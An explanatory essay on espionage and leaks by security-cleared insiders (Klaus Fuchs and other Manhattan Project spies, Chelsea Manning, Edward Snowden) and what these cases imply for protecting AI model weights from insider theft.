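# Leaks by cleared insiders and what they imply for protecting AI model weights

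## What is a cleared insider, and what is a clearance meant to prevent?

A security clearance is a government agency's decision, made after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. A cleared insider is a person with a clearance who uses authorised access to disclose or remove protected information. Examples include Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the wartime Los Alamos laboratory who gave the Soviet Union secrets of the atomic bomb, and the Air National Guard member behind the 2023 leak of intelligence documents on Discord, a chat platform. Both men had access to the secrets through their jobs.

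The American clearance system has roots in the Second World War and took its present shape from the early 1950s on. About 4.2 million people held clearances in October 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), a primer for members of Congress. A Pentagon official gave the Senate the same figure in 2023. Nearly 1.4 million held Top Secret clearances, the highest level. Close to a third of all holders worked for private contractors or fell into a small residual category that the official count groups with contractors. The total also includes people an agency has found eligible but who don't currently need to see anything secret.

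### Levels and steps

The three levels rank information by the harm its disclosure would do. Under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), the presidential instruction that governs classification, information is Confidential if officials can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security. It is Secret if they can reasonably expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they can reasonably expect "exceptionally grave damage". A person cleared for one level is also eligible for access to information at the levels below it.

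Two further categories usually go with Top Secret, though neither is a fourth level. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) concerns intelligence sources and methods. Special access programs protect particular projects, such as a weapon in development. Both have stricter rules on who gets access. The 2009 order allows officials to create a special access program only when the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary criteria for access are not enough.

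A federal agency has to sponsor a person for a clearance, for a position that requires access to classified information. People cannot apply on their own, and private companies cannot grant clearances. The candidate, who must be a US citizen, with limited exceptions, then fills in a long questionnaire that covers past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts and similar matters. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a part of the Pentagon, investigates candidates for most agencies and conducts about 95 percent of federal background investigations. According to DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process*, investigators may search the records of police, courts, employers, schools and creditors, question friends, neighbours, landlords and co-workers, and interview the candidate. Some agencies, including the CIA, also use a polygraph test.

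The investigators send a report to the sponsoring agency, where federal employees decide the case by weighing the report against 13 guidelines, a step called adjudication. The guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct, psychological conditions and past handling of protected information, among other things. Adjudicators also consider how recent the conduct was, whether it forms a pattern, and what might excuse it, so a candidate with debts or a history of drug use can still receive a clearance. Many of these judgments are similar to those a careful employer or bank would make.

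The clearance process takes time but costs fairly little. In 2023 DCSA charged other agencies $420 for the lighter of its two usual clearance investigations and $5,410 for the fuller one. *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, by a former intelligence official in Homeland Security Newswire, cites an average of 206 days for the fastest 90 percent of new Top Secret clearances as of early 2025, against a goal of 114. Because agencies can grant interim access, some people see secrets before their investigation is finished.

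A completed clearance does not by itself give the holder access to any files. For access, the White House's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) requires a favourable adjudication, a demonstrated need to know the particular information, and a signed nondisclosure agreement. Holders must then report changes in their lives that bear on their eligibility. Automated record checks, known as continuous vetting, are replacing the older system of reinvestigating holders every few years.

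The clearance process determines whether a person is "able and willing" to safeguard classified information, according to DCSA's *FAQs* for company security officers. It is therefore meant to prevent both deliberate betrayal and the loss of secrets through carelessness, drink or poor judgment. Officials use a person's past to predict their conduct. Under the 1995 order, they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which in practice means refusing the clearance.

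One provision of that order suggests that its drafters had in mind someone who sells secrets to another government. Everyone with access must consent in advance to a search of their bank, credit and foreign travel records. Investigators may search those records in three situations: when credible information suggests that the person is disclosing secrets to a foreign power, when the person has heavy debts or unexplained wealth, and when the person had the chance to pass on material that a foreign power is known to have obtained. An unpaid leaker who sends documents to a newspaper may show none of these signs.

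*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the Pentagon's personnel security research centre, examined 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences. Among the 67 who began in 1990 or later, 68 percent received no payment, and money was a motive for only 28 percent, down from 45 percent among those who began in the 1980s. These percentages are a rough guide to cleared insiders, because the study covers only cases on the public record, includes export violations and other offences besides handing secrets to a foreign service, and counts some people who never held a clearance.

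### Need-to-know, compartments and privileged users

A clearance establishes that a person may be trusted with secrets. Other rules limit what that person can access. A hospital has everyday versions of both.

Suppose a hospital checks a nurse's references and criminal record before hiring her. That check is her clearance, and it makes her fit to handle patients' records in general. But she may open only the charts of patients she is treating, not the chart of a neighbour on another ward. This is need-to-know, the rule that a person may see only what the job requires.

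In government, the person who already holds classified information judges whether to share it. The 1995 White House order makes each holder responsible for checking that the person asking is eligible and has a real need, and for challenging requests that look unfounded. But the 2009 White House order also requires agencies to make classified information accessible "to the maximum extent possible" to people who meet the conditions, so officials can break the rules by sharing too little as well as too much.

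Now suppose the hospital treats its own staff and keeps their charts in a separate file that only a dozen people on a list can open. A nurse who is not on the list cannot open it, even if she is just as senior and well vetted as those who are. That file is a compartment, and SCI and special access programs work the same way. According to *Security Clearance Frequently Asked Questions*, from the trade site ClearanceJobs, ordinary classified information requires only an informal decision about need-to-know, while a compartment requires a formal one. After a loss, investigators can also use the list to decide whom to question first.

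The technician who backs up the hospital's computerised records treats no patients and has no reason to read any chart, yet his work may give him the technical power to copy all of them, including those in the separate file. He is a *privileged user*, which the glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards body, defines as a person authorised, "and therefore, trusted", to perform security functions that ordinary users may not. Even if the hospital applies need-to-know strictly to every nurse, the technician may still be able to copy every chart. For a study of insiders, the important part is this gap between what a privileged user can reach and what his work requires him to read.

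Two-person integrity is the rule that a sensitive action or place requires two authorised people at once. In a hospital, for example, two nurses open the morphine cupboard together, count the ampoules and sign. The nearest official definition, NIST's entry for *two-person control*, adds that each person must be capable of detecting an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. A porter who turns the second key without knowing what dose the patient should have would appear to follow the rule without serving its purpose, as would an engineer who approves a colleague's command without understanding what it does.

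### Espionage, leaking and accidents

People disclose secrets on purpose or by accident, and those who do it on purpose have quite different aims. In *Why Spy Now?*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Ursula Wilder (2017) distinguishes three cases. In espionage, a person secretly gives classified information to a party they understand to be working against their own country, usually through a handler, a foreign intelligence officer trained in managing agents. In leaking, a person makes the information public without authorisation, mostly through journalists or the internet. In what Wilder calls spilling, a person discloses the information unintentionally, for example by sending a secret attachment to an uncleared address.

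Wilder calls both deliberate acts "spying" because both abuse an insider's access. Distinguishing "spying" from "leaking" is more useful when the question is detection. It also helps to broaden her definition of "leaking" slightly to include showing secrets to private people who have no right to them, such as the members of a chat group.

According to Wilder, a handler aims to keep the spy undetected and the information flowing. Copying helps because the original stays in place, so the agency may have no reason to investigate. The spy can then continue for as long as he keeps his job and is willing to take the risk.

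A leaker's disclosure usually becomes public, often because the leaker intends it to. Once documents appear in a newspaper, officials know that material has been leaked, can see at least some of it, and can ask who had access. They learn this after the harm is done, though, and the leaker may still hide his name. Someone who discloses a secret by accident has not planned to conceal it and may well report the mistake.

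This difference distorts any list of known cases, because a leak that reaches the press is already public, while a successful spy is counted only if somebody later finds him. Prosecutors' habits also affect the record. In Herbig's study, 94 percent of offenders who began before 1980 committed classic espionage, the passing of controlled national security information to a foreign government, compared with 78 percent of those who began from 1990 on. She attributes the fall to the authorities' growing readiness to treat leaks and other offences as espionage, so it does not prove that foreign services have lost interest in recruiting.

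### What a thief would want from an AI company

The secret that concerns AI developers most is a model's weights, the huge set of numbers that make up a modern AI model. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's output on a vast body of text and other data is good enough to use. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, explains the value of a copy by comparing what the developer paid with what a thief would need. Training took a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, on top of the data and years of research. Running a stolen model of that generation would have cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the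 plan for how the weights fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights. Newer models have long overtaken the ones behind these 2024 figures, but the large gap between the two costs matters more than the exact amounts.

Stealing a model saves the thief the cost of training it and also frees them from the company's controls. A company that offers a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines. For a foreign state or a criminal group, that freedom may be worth more than the money saved on training.

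Governments have begun to treat the protection of AI models as a matter of national security. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that President Trump's June 2026 memo directs agencies to protect frontier models, the most capable of their time, and the data centers that power them from foreign adversaries. Some people would go further, as far as government control of the work. They claim that frontier AI would be safer from theft if its developers ran their staff and sites like a classified program. Employees would hold clearances, and the weights would sit in a compartment at guarded sites under constant monitoring.

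### Three tasks

A defence against insiders has to keep the wrong people out, limit what each person can take, and detect and stop a theft in time, whether the secret is a bomb design or a file of model weights. Clearances serve almost entirely to keep the wrong people out. Need-to-know, compartments and two-person integrity limit what those inside can take. Detecting a theft depends on logs, alarms, colleagues who speak up, and user activity monitoring, which records and analyses what people do on an organisation's computers.

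When one task is done poorly, the others matter more. If vetting cannot identify future spies, the limits on access have to stop even people everyone trusts. If privileged users can get around those limits, someone has to notice when they do.

How soon an insider must be caught depends on the secret. A spy who copies documents month after month can do great harm, but catching him partway through protects the documents he hasn't yet copied. Once a full copy of a model's weights has left the building, identifying the culprit later may put him in prison but won't undo the leak. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. An alarm therefore has to go off while the weights are still being copied or transferred.

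## How did Soviet spies work inside the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, had background checks, guarded sites and strict rules on who could know what. But at least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico where its scientists designed the weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory, the wartime site's successor, judges that Klaus Fuchs was by far the most damaging. His case is unusually well documented because Britain has released the files of MI5, its domestic security service. British officials had reason to look into Fuchs from 1934 onwards, but until 1949 they let him carry on each time.

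### A refugee with rare skills

Fuchs joined the German Communist Party in the early 1930s and fled to Britain when the Nazis came to power in 1933. He became a physicist and spent time at Bristol and Edinburgh. In 1940 Britain held him in Canada as an enemy national. His release was recommended as early as 14 October that year, according to Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a post on an independent researcher's blog that draws on the official files. He was back in Edinburgh in 1941.

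Rudolf Peierls, another refugee from Germany, was by then a leading figure in Tube Alloys, the British bomb project. He worked at Birmingham University and was badly short of people. He also had more reason than most to fear that Hitler's scientists would get the bomb first, as *A critical mass of secrets* (Harris, 2020) recounts. He asked for Fuchs, and officials at first agreed only on the condition that he not tell Fuchs what the work was about. Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* quotes Peierls's later recollection that he replied that Fuchs would be useless unless he knew exactly what they were trying to do, and that there was "no half-way house". The officials gave way. Coldspur notes that Fuchs advanced on the project while the slow formal checks were still under way, which horrified some MI5 staff when they learned of it.

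Fuchs moved in with the Peierls family. In a talk published by the University of Oxford (2020), his biographer Frank Close describes him as almost a son to them.

Fuchs volunteered to spy. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, he approached Jürgen Kuczynski, an exiled German communist, and offered to pass on what he knew. A Soviet intelligence document dates his recruitment to August 1941, while MI5's short history of the case, *Klaus Fuchs*, puts the approach in late 1941. Fuchs himself confessed to spying from 1942. If the earliest date is right, he had been on the project for only a few months. He believed that the Soviets, as allies, had a right to know about the bomb. He was not motivated by money, so a search of his bank records, which American rules now allow in suspicious cases, would probably have found nothing.

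Britain also made Fuchs a citizen during the war. After his conviction, a member of the House of Lords asked whether a committee should examine future citizenship applications. The Lord Chancellor replied that officials had followed the normal procedure with Fuchs and that he doubted a committee would add any security (Hansard, the record of Parliament, 1950).

### What MI5 knew

In 1934 the German consul in Bristol gave the first warning about Fuchs, accurately telling the local chief constable that he had been a communist and had spoken for the party in election campaigns. British officials distrusted the information because it came from the Gestapo. *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003), a BBC report on the released files, found no sign that anyone ever examined the warning, although the prime minister, Clement Attlee, claimed after Fuchs's trial that somebody had.

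In 1941, when Fuchs was about to start secret work, MI5 asked the Birmingham police whether his political activities or associates had attracted attention. The chief constable said they had not and added that Peierls vouched for him. Peierls was sincere, but he also needed Fuchs on his staff.

By January 1943 an informant had told Daphne Bosanquet, an MI5 officer, that Fuchs took part in the usual communist propaganda work but was never prominent in it. Fuchs had already been in touch with the Soviets for a year or so. Bosanquet had his mail checked for two weeks and concluded that he was unlikely to be in close contact with anyone of interest. She wrote that MI5 could safely let him continue in his job because he had been there for some time without causing trouble. A colleague named Hughes objected that such a man would cause no trouble but might well be passing information on. He thought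 MI5 should instead consider whether someone others had called clever and dangerous should have access to the most secret information. MI5 cleared Fuchs to go to America anyway. One officer, Major Garrett, thought he would be "rather safer" there because he would find it hard to meet communists.

MI5 had another chance to catch Fuchs after the war. In February 1946 Alan Nunn May, a British atomic scientist, confessed to having spied for the Soviet Union, and MI5 re-examined its records on physicists who were foreign-born or had far-left views. By then Fuchs had a senior post at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. The MI5 officer Michael Serpell argued that Fuchs's quiet political behaviour did not reduce the danger, but Roger Hollis, a future head of the service, saw no reason to think that Fuchs was a spy. Harwell's security officer, Henry Arnold, had doubts about Fuchs, and MI5 put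 Fuchs under surveillance for several months from January 1947. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) explains that the surveillance found nothing because Fuchs had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. In 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers over their communist connections but kept Fuchs, who became its head of theoretical physics.

Most of these inquiries asked whether Fuchs was politically active in Britain. A working spy has good reason to keep quiet about politics, so MI5 should have expected his silence whether he was innocent or guilty. Hughes and Serpell both saw this at the time.

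MI5's choice to clear scientists with communist sympathies was harder than it looks now. The Soviet Union was an ally from the summer of 1941, and MI5 cleared a significant number of these scientists. According to Kassimeris and Price, it would have refused them in peacetime, but winning the war came first. Few of them are known to have spied. Rejecting them all would have stopped Fuchs, but it would also have deprived the project of many loyal people whose skills were very hard to replace.

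### The Americans take Britain's word

Fuchs came to the United States in late 1943 with a team of British scientists. The Americans did not investigate him. According to the FBI's file on the case, General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, relied on an assurance that British security had cleared the whole team. The FBI could not easily have stepped in, because it had agreed with the Army in 1943 to leave people on the bomb project alone unless military intelligence asked for help. The FBI did ask who the British scientists were, and the project's managers gave it Fuchs's name in March 1944, but they never asked it to investigate him or any of the others.

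The British held back what they knew about Fuchs. In 1944 Garrett wrote that it did not seem desirable to mention Fuchs's "proclivities" to the American authorities. Groves therefore had the British review's conclusion without the evidence, and he had no way of knowing that some MI5 officers disagreed with it.

The same thing happened in peacetime. In October 1947 a British office in Washington asked the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, to clear Fuchs for a visit. The commission cleared him by letter 16 days later, and the FBI had no record of being asked even to check his name. The commission's general manager later explained that it accepted British and Canadian clearances just as those countries accepted American ones.

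A check might have found reasons to suspect Fuchs. By September 1949 the FBI was able to tell the British that his name was in the notebook of Israel Halperin, a Canadian suspect in an earlier spy case, and on a list of communists and Soviet agents in a captured German document. His sister's husband in Massachusetts had also belonged to the Communist Party. These details come from a memo in which the FBI blamed others for the failure, and it is unclear how much of this information the bureau had by 1947.

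### Why Los Alamos let its scientists talk

Groves strictly enforced need-to-know for whole sites as well as individuals. At Oak Ridge, the Tennessee complex that enriched uranium, operators could watch their dials for months without learning that the product was meant for a bomb.

Los Alamos relaxed the rule. Designing a bomb raised problems that crossed specialities. For example, the people who shaped the explosives had to know how the metal inside would behave when squeezed, and the people who studied the metal had to know what the explosives could do. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued that scientists could solve such problems only by discussing them freely, and Groves reluctantly agreed. A fence, guards and censors who read the post guarded the laboratory's secrets from the outside world, but scientists inside could go to regular meetings where colleagues described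 progress and difficulties across the whole programme.

Peierls had made this argument in Birmingham. It was probably right, and it gave Fuchs a legitimate reason to learn a great deal. He worked under Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, and developed some of the methods himself, so he had little need to steal from other people's files.

### What Fuchs passed

In Britain, Fuchs had given documents to Ursula Beurton, an agent of Soviet military intelligence, at meetings in Banbury, Oxfordshire. In America, his contact was Harry Gold, a US citizen who had worked for the Soviets since 1934. Fuchs knew him only as "Raymond".

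Fuchs first worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating the kind of uranium a bomb needs from the much more common kind. In June 1944 Soviet intelligence received one of his technical reports on this work. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, and he and Gold later met in Santa Fe, the nearest city. In all, according to a CERN Courier review of Close's biography of Fuchs, he gave the Soviets a complete account of the plutonium bomb the Americans tested in July 1945, directions for making the first stage of a uranium bomb, and his notes on the physicist Enrico Fermi's lectures about the hydrogen bomb.

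Some of this was on paper, which a guard could in principle have found in Fuchs's bag. But much of its value came from his understanding of the work, which let him choose what mattered, explain it and answer questions about it. When FBI agents interviewed him in a British prison in 1950, he gave them a signed statement with detailed technical information about what he had passed on years before. A search at the gate can't stop that sort of knowledge from leaving, and its equivalent in AI is what developers call algorithmic insights.

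### Venona and the confession

Fuchs went on spying after he returned to Britain in 1946. He was exposed through Venona, a project that American codebreakers had begun in 1943, later with British help, to read coded Soviet cables. Soviet intelligence had been careless with its codes, so the codebreakers were able to decipher many of the cables, some of which described meetings between Gold and a source codenamed REST.

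The cables indicated that REST was a member of the British team in America who had passed on documents in 1944, but they did not give the spy's real name. Investigators narrowed the suspects to Fuchs and Peierls. On 29 August 1949 the FBI obtained a copy of a report REST had handed over, which listed K. Fuchs as the author. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that month.

MI5 was now fairly sure that Fuchs was a spy, but it had no evidence it could use in court. It could not reveal Venona, and it found nothing incriminating in his letters and telephone calls, so it needed a confession. Fuchs reported that his father had accepted a university post in communist East Germany, which was a possible security problem for a man in his position. William Skardon, an experienced interrogator, used this as a pretext for a series of friendly talks with him. In December 1949 Skardon told Fuchs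 that MI5 knew about his spying, and Fuchs denied it. Fuchs confessed in late January 1950, about a week after admitting the truth to his mistress, according to Reynolds.

Police arrested Fuchs on 2 February. He pleaded guilty at a 90-minute trial on 1 March and received the maximum sentence of 14 years in prison. The National Archives notes in its catalogue that the conviction rested solely on his confession and that the investigation produced no evidence of espionage. If Fuchs had kept denying everything, MI5 could have removed him from Harwell but would have struggled to convict him.

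### The other spies

The FBI arrested Fuchs's courier, Gold, in May 1950. He led investigators to another source at Los Alamos, David Greenglass, a machinist who had served there as an Army technician. By July the FBI had also arrested Greenglass's brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg.

For the next 45 years Fuchs and Greenglass were the only Los Alamos spies known to the public. In 1995 the American government released the Venona cables, which identified Theodore Hall, a young physicist who had worked on the plutonium bomb. The authorities had identified him long before but never prosecuted him. The cables' secrecy was an obstacle in his case too, and unlike Fuchs, he did not confess.

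The fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, was not publicly known until Klehr and Haynes (2019) named him in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, an article in the CIA's journal. He was an Army technician with some training in electrical engineering who worked at Oak Ridge and then, from 1944 to 1946, at Los Alamos. During the first bomb test, he was in a unit that measured the ground shock.

Seborer had trouble with vetting only after the war, when he worked for the Navy. In 1949 his commanding officer recommended removing him as a security risk because of his communist associations, but a review board overturned the decision. He resigned in 1951, sailed for Europe a month later and eventually settled in Moscow, where he died in 2015. The Navy vetters who were right to worry about him did not know that he had been a spy. The FBI first learned of his spying from an informant inside the American Communist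 Party. In 1955 a lawyer who had acted as Seborer's go-between told the informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". The FBI kept its inquiries discreet because a wider investigation might have exposed the informant.

It is still unclear how much Seborer gave away. The lawyer's claim sounds serious, and the Soviet Union awarded Seborer a medal in 1964. But Soviet intelligence headquarters wrote in a 1947 message that his group had "hardly been used" for espionage. Klehr and Haynes suggest that the group may have earlier supplied Soviet military intelligence, a separate service, which would reconcile the two accounts.

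George Koval, a technician at Oak Ridge, was an agent of the same service. In 1944 the FBI secretly searched the New York flat of a Soviet intelligence officer and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Klehr and Haynes write that the notes could have come from Koval, but Seborer was also working at Oak Ridge at the time. Koval became widely known only in 2007, when Russia honoured him after his death.

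| Spy | Role | What he passed | Known to the authorities | Known to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist, New York and Los Alamos | Work on uranium separation, a full description of the plutonium bomb, notes on the hydrogen bomb | 1949, through Venona | 1950 |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist, Los Alamos | A sample of part of the plutonium bomb's trigger | 1950, through Gold | 1950 |
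| Theodore Hall | Junior physicist, Los Alamos | Information on the plutonium bomb | Early in the Cold War, through Venona | 1995 |
| George Koval | Army technician, Oak Ridge | Uncertain, possibly notes on experiments | After he had left the country | 2007 |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos | Uncertain | 1955, through an informant | 2019 |

Both Venona and the informant were sources outside the project. No guard, colleague or wartime security check at the laboratory is known to have exposed any of these men.

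### Did compartmentation fail?

Compartmentation limited what some of the project's many spies could give away. Fuchs and Greenglass worked at the same laboratory and dealt with the same courier, but Fuchs gave away far more. Greenglass machined models of the implosion lens, an arrangement of explosives that squeezes the plutonium until it detonates, and he gave the Soviets a sample of part of the trigger. Fuchs described the whole bomb. Compartmentation limited him much less than Greenglass because his job required him to know so much.

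The comparison is imperfect because Fuchs was a first-rate physicist, while Greenglass might not have been able to explain the complete design even if someone had shown it to him. Some of the gap between them reflects what each man could understand rather than what the rules allowed him to see. Klehr and Haynes also use Greenglass to make nearly the opposite point, that even an Army technician had access to sensitive material. The lens was one of the hardest parts of the weapon to get right, so a small part of the secret could still be very valuable.

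A minor source was also useful for checking a major one. When the first reports of Western atomic research arrived in 1941, Lavrenti Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, thought they were probably a ploy to lure the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end, according to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*. A sample or sketch from a second person who had never met Fuchs would have made Fuchs's reports easier to believe. Compartments limit what each spy can take, but they offer less protection when several spies work for the same government.

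### How much time did the spies save?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 49 months after the first American test, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). The Soviet test stunned Western scientists. Max Perutz, a chemist who had been interned with Fuchs, recalled in the London Review of Books that he and others had believed Stalin first heard of the bomb from President Truman in the summer of 1945.

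In the Cambridge doctoral thesis *British and American counter-intelligence and the atom spies, 1941-1950*, Gibbs concludes that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least a year. On that estimate, the Soviets would otherwise have needed five years or more after the American test. Other historians commonly put the gain at about two years, and some put it higher.

The disagreement is largely about what was holding the Soviet Union back. If the main obstacle was the design, the spies saved a great deal of trial and error, since the first Soviet bomb was in effect a copy of one the Americans had already shown to work. But before they could use the design, the Soviets had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants to make plutonium, and documents could shorten that work only so much. Soviet scientists also had to check what they received, in case it was disinformation,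 as Beria suspected.

Any estimate of the harm Fuchs did should also account for his work for the Allies. MI5 credits him with a key role in the Manhattan Project and with many of the designs, equations and techniques behind the first bombs. If officials had turned him away in 1941, the Soviet bomb would probably have come later, but the American one might have too.

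## How could Manning and Snowden remove so much?

Klaus Fuchs passed secrets to Soviet couriers in meetings over several years, whereas Chelsea Manning, an Army private in Iraq, gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material, within a few months in 2010. Officials later estimated that Edward Snowden took about 1.5 million documents when he left the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, in 2013. Neither Manning nor Snowden held a senior post or needed advanced computer skills. Both worked on networks that let one person open far more than the job required, and copying a whole database took little more effort than copying a single file.

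### A junior analyst in Iraq

Manning, then known as Bradley, joined the Army in 2007 and trained as an intelligence analyst. The U.S. Army Court of Criminal Appeals described her career in its 2018 appeal decision, *United States v. Manning*. She obtained a clearance, then a higher one that covered compartmented information, and she signed two nondisclosure agreements in 2008. That June she made a slide show on security, in which she advised against posting sensitive information on the internet. In October 2009 she deployed to Forward Operating Base Hammer, east of Baghdad.

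Part of Manning's job was to download the Army's reports of attacks and other incidents and plot them on maps so that commanders could see patterns. On SIPRNet, the Secret-level network she used, she could also read incident reports from Afghanistan, assessments of detainees at Guantanamo Bay and the State Department's diplomatic cables. As an analyst with a brigade in Iraq, she had no obvious need for a cable from the American embassy in Reykjavik, but she found one by searching, and it was among the first documents she gave WikiLeaks.

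The network was this open partly because of the attacks of September 2001. The CIA and the FBI had each held information about some of the hijackers beforehand but had not combined it. In 2004, the official commission on the attacks urged the government to make a habit of sharing information rather than guarding it. Agencies connected their databases, and the State Department made many of its cables searchable from the military's network. A soldier could then find a useful report without knowing that it existed or whom to ask for it.

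The change dealt with a real failure, but it also meant that the holder of a document no longer judged who needed to know its contents. Anyone with a clearance and an account could often read what was on a shared database. Compartments kept their separate access lists, but Manning took her documents mainly from the shared network.

### What her superiors saw

Unnamed officials told reporters what an Army inquiry under Lieutenant General Robert Caslen had found. *Specialist Advised Not to Deploy Bradley Manning*, by Jaffe and Nakashima, reported that a mental health specialist at Fort Drum, Manning's base in New York, had recommended against sending her to Iraq. Her direct supervisor had given the same advice after she threw chairs and shouted at higher-ranking soldiers, according to press reports and testimony collected in O'Brien's *US v Pfc. Manning, Secretary of the Army 15-6* (2012).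 The unit was short of analysts, so commanders took her anyway and hoped to deal with the problem in Iraq. Once there, each assumed someone else was handling it.

A warrant officer testified that in December 2009 Manning tipped over a table and dumped the computers on the floor while another soldier was counselling her for being late (The Washington Times, 2013). Her lawyer said a master sergeant disabled her weapon that month out of concern for her mental health. She kept her access to the classified network, and in January she sent WikiLeaks the incident reports from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

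The unit's security representative, a staff sergeant, was supposed to act on such signs. He was responsible for recommending action on soldiers' clearances and for the security of the room where analysts worked. According to the defence's list of proposed witnesses, which O'Brien quotes, he had repeatedly urged a superior to remove Manning from the Army, but would testify that he never carried out his duties as security representative. He invoked his right to silence at the pretrial hearing, so nobody questioned him about this there.

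The inquiry did not fault the original decision to clear Manning. One official told Jaffe and Nakashima that something happened in her personal life after she joined. On that view, her vetting was sound at the time, and the failure was that nobody reconsidered her access later. The warning signs did not point to leaking in particular, since many soldiers lose their tempers without leaking secrets, but they were surely enough to justify a review of her access.

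Caslen's team also criticised security in the room. Supervisors let soldiers bring in music discs, and Manning used rewritable discs to carry files out. With proper procedures, she would still have had access to the databases but would have needed another way to get the files out of the building. A second official said that such procedures would have made the leak impossible, which may be too strong. The officer responsible for the unit's computer security said in a sworn statement that "we were given just enough knowledge to screw things up". The Army took action against 15 people.

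### What she took, and how the Army found out

The Iraq incident reports alone came to more than 400,000 records. Over the following months, Manning also took about 700 detainee assessments, a report on an airstrike in Afghanistan, and a video of an American helicopter crew shooting people in Baghdad, including two Reuters journalists. She also downloaded about 250,000 diplomatic cables. Her charges covered more than 700,000 documents, according to MPR News' *Manning's conviction, 35-year sentence upheld* (2014).

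One of the files was a report in which the Army Counterintelligence Center judged WikiLeaks a potential threat because people might leak sensitive or classified Army information to it. Manning read the report on the classified network and sent it to WikiLeaks, which published it on 15 March 2010.

WikiLeaks had already posted the Reykjavik cable by then, and it released the helicopter video on 5 April. Officials could therefore see that someone was leaking, but the network had hundreds of thousands of users, so the list of suspects was very long.

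Manning eventually identified herself. On 20 May she began chatting online with Adrian Lamo, a former hacker she had never met, and told him what she had done. She said she could have sold the material to Russia or China but that it belonged "in the public domain". Lamo reported her on 25 May, and the Army confined her within a week. By then WikiLeaks had held the war reports for about four months.

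In 2013 a military judge convicted Manning of 20 offences, six of them under the Espionage Act, and sentenced her to 35 years. President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017.

### The reforms of 2011

Obama responded to Manning's leak in October 2011 with Executive Order 13587. It made agency heads responsible for protecting classified information on their computer networks, and required every agency with such a network to appoint a senior official and set up a programme to detect insider threats. The order also created the National Insider Threat Task Force, led by the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, to write common standards and help agencies meet them. Separately, agencies cut the number of people who could copy classified files to discs and other removable media.

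The order kept information sharing as a goal alongside security. The government did not want to return to the arrangements of 2001, so it left networks fairly open and tried to monitor the people using them more closely. This approach works only if the monitoring is in place.

Much of the government did not yet have it in place by 2013. The White House had issued the task force's minimum standards only in November 2012, about seven months before newspapers published Snowden's first documents. Congress later directed the intelligence agencies to apply the standards fully to their Top Secret networks by October 2014. Homeland Security Today reported that an audit by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found the Pentagon had a mixed record on the changes Obama had ordered after Manning.

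### How Snowden kept his clearance

The fullest official account of Snowden is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures of Former National Security Agency Contractor* (2016), which the committee adopted unanimously. However, to avoid interfering with a possible trial, committee staff did not interview Snowden or his co-workers and relied instead on officials who had read reports of interviews with them. The public version is also heavily redacted. The review is hostile to Snowden throughout, although many of its details come from personnel records.

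Snowden first got a Top Secret clearance in 2005 to work as a security guard at a University of Maryland research centre. He became a CIA contractor and then, in 2006, a CIA employee in an entry-level computer support job. He did not get on with his managers, one of whom recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour in roughly six months.

In March 2009 Perot Systems, a contractor that Dell later bought, sponsored Snowden for work at the NSA. On 31 March the NSA looked him up in the database that intelligence agencies share to verify clearances and found nothing against him. An entry appeared in his record about three weeks later, but the NSA had already checked and did not learn of it. The published report blacks out the entry's contents. It was serious enough that in 2010, when Dell tried to move Snowden to a CIA contract, the CIA refused him access to its information. Dell put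 him on leave and then found him a job that needed no clearance.

Snowden was due for a periodic reinvestigation, which a private company, U.S. Information Services, completed in May 2011 and which reported nothing derogatory. After the leak, the government's counterintelligence office reviewed the reinvestigation and called it incomplete. The company's investigators had not tried to verify his CIA employment or speak to his supervisors there. They also had not checked his account of a past security violation, and they obtained character references only from his mother and his girlfriend.

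One agency had turned Snowden away while another continued to accept him. In early 2012 he passed a counterintelligence polygraph on his second attempt, after the first was inconclusive. That March he moved to an NSA site in Hawaii as a systems administrator employed by Dell.

It is hard to know what a better reinvestigation would have changed. The CIA's complaints were about Snowden's immaturity and disregard for the chain of command, and the committee says it is unclear whether the NSA would have treated him differently if it had known about them.

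### What an administrator could reach

Snowden's job in Hawaii was to keep computers running and move files between internal servers for other people to use. As a privileged user, he could read those files, though he had little need to.

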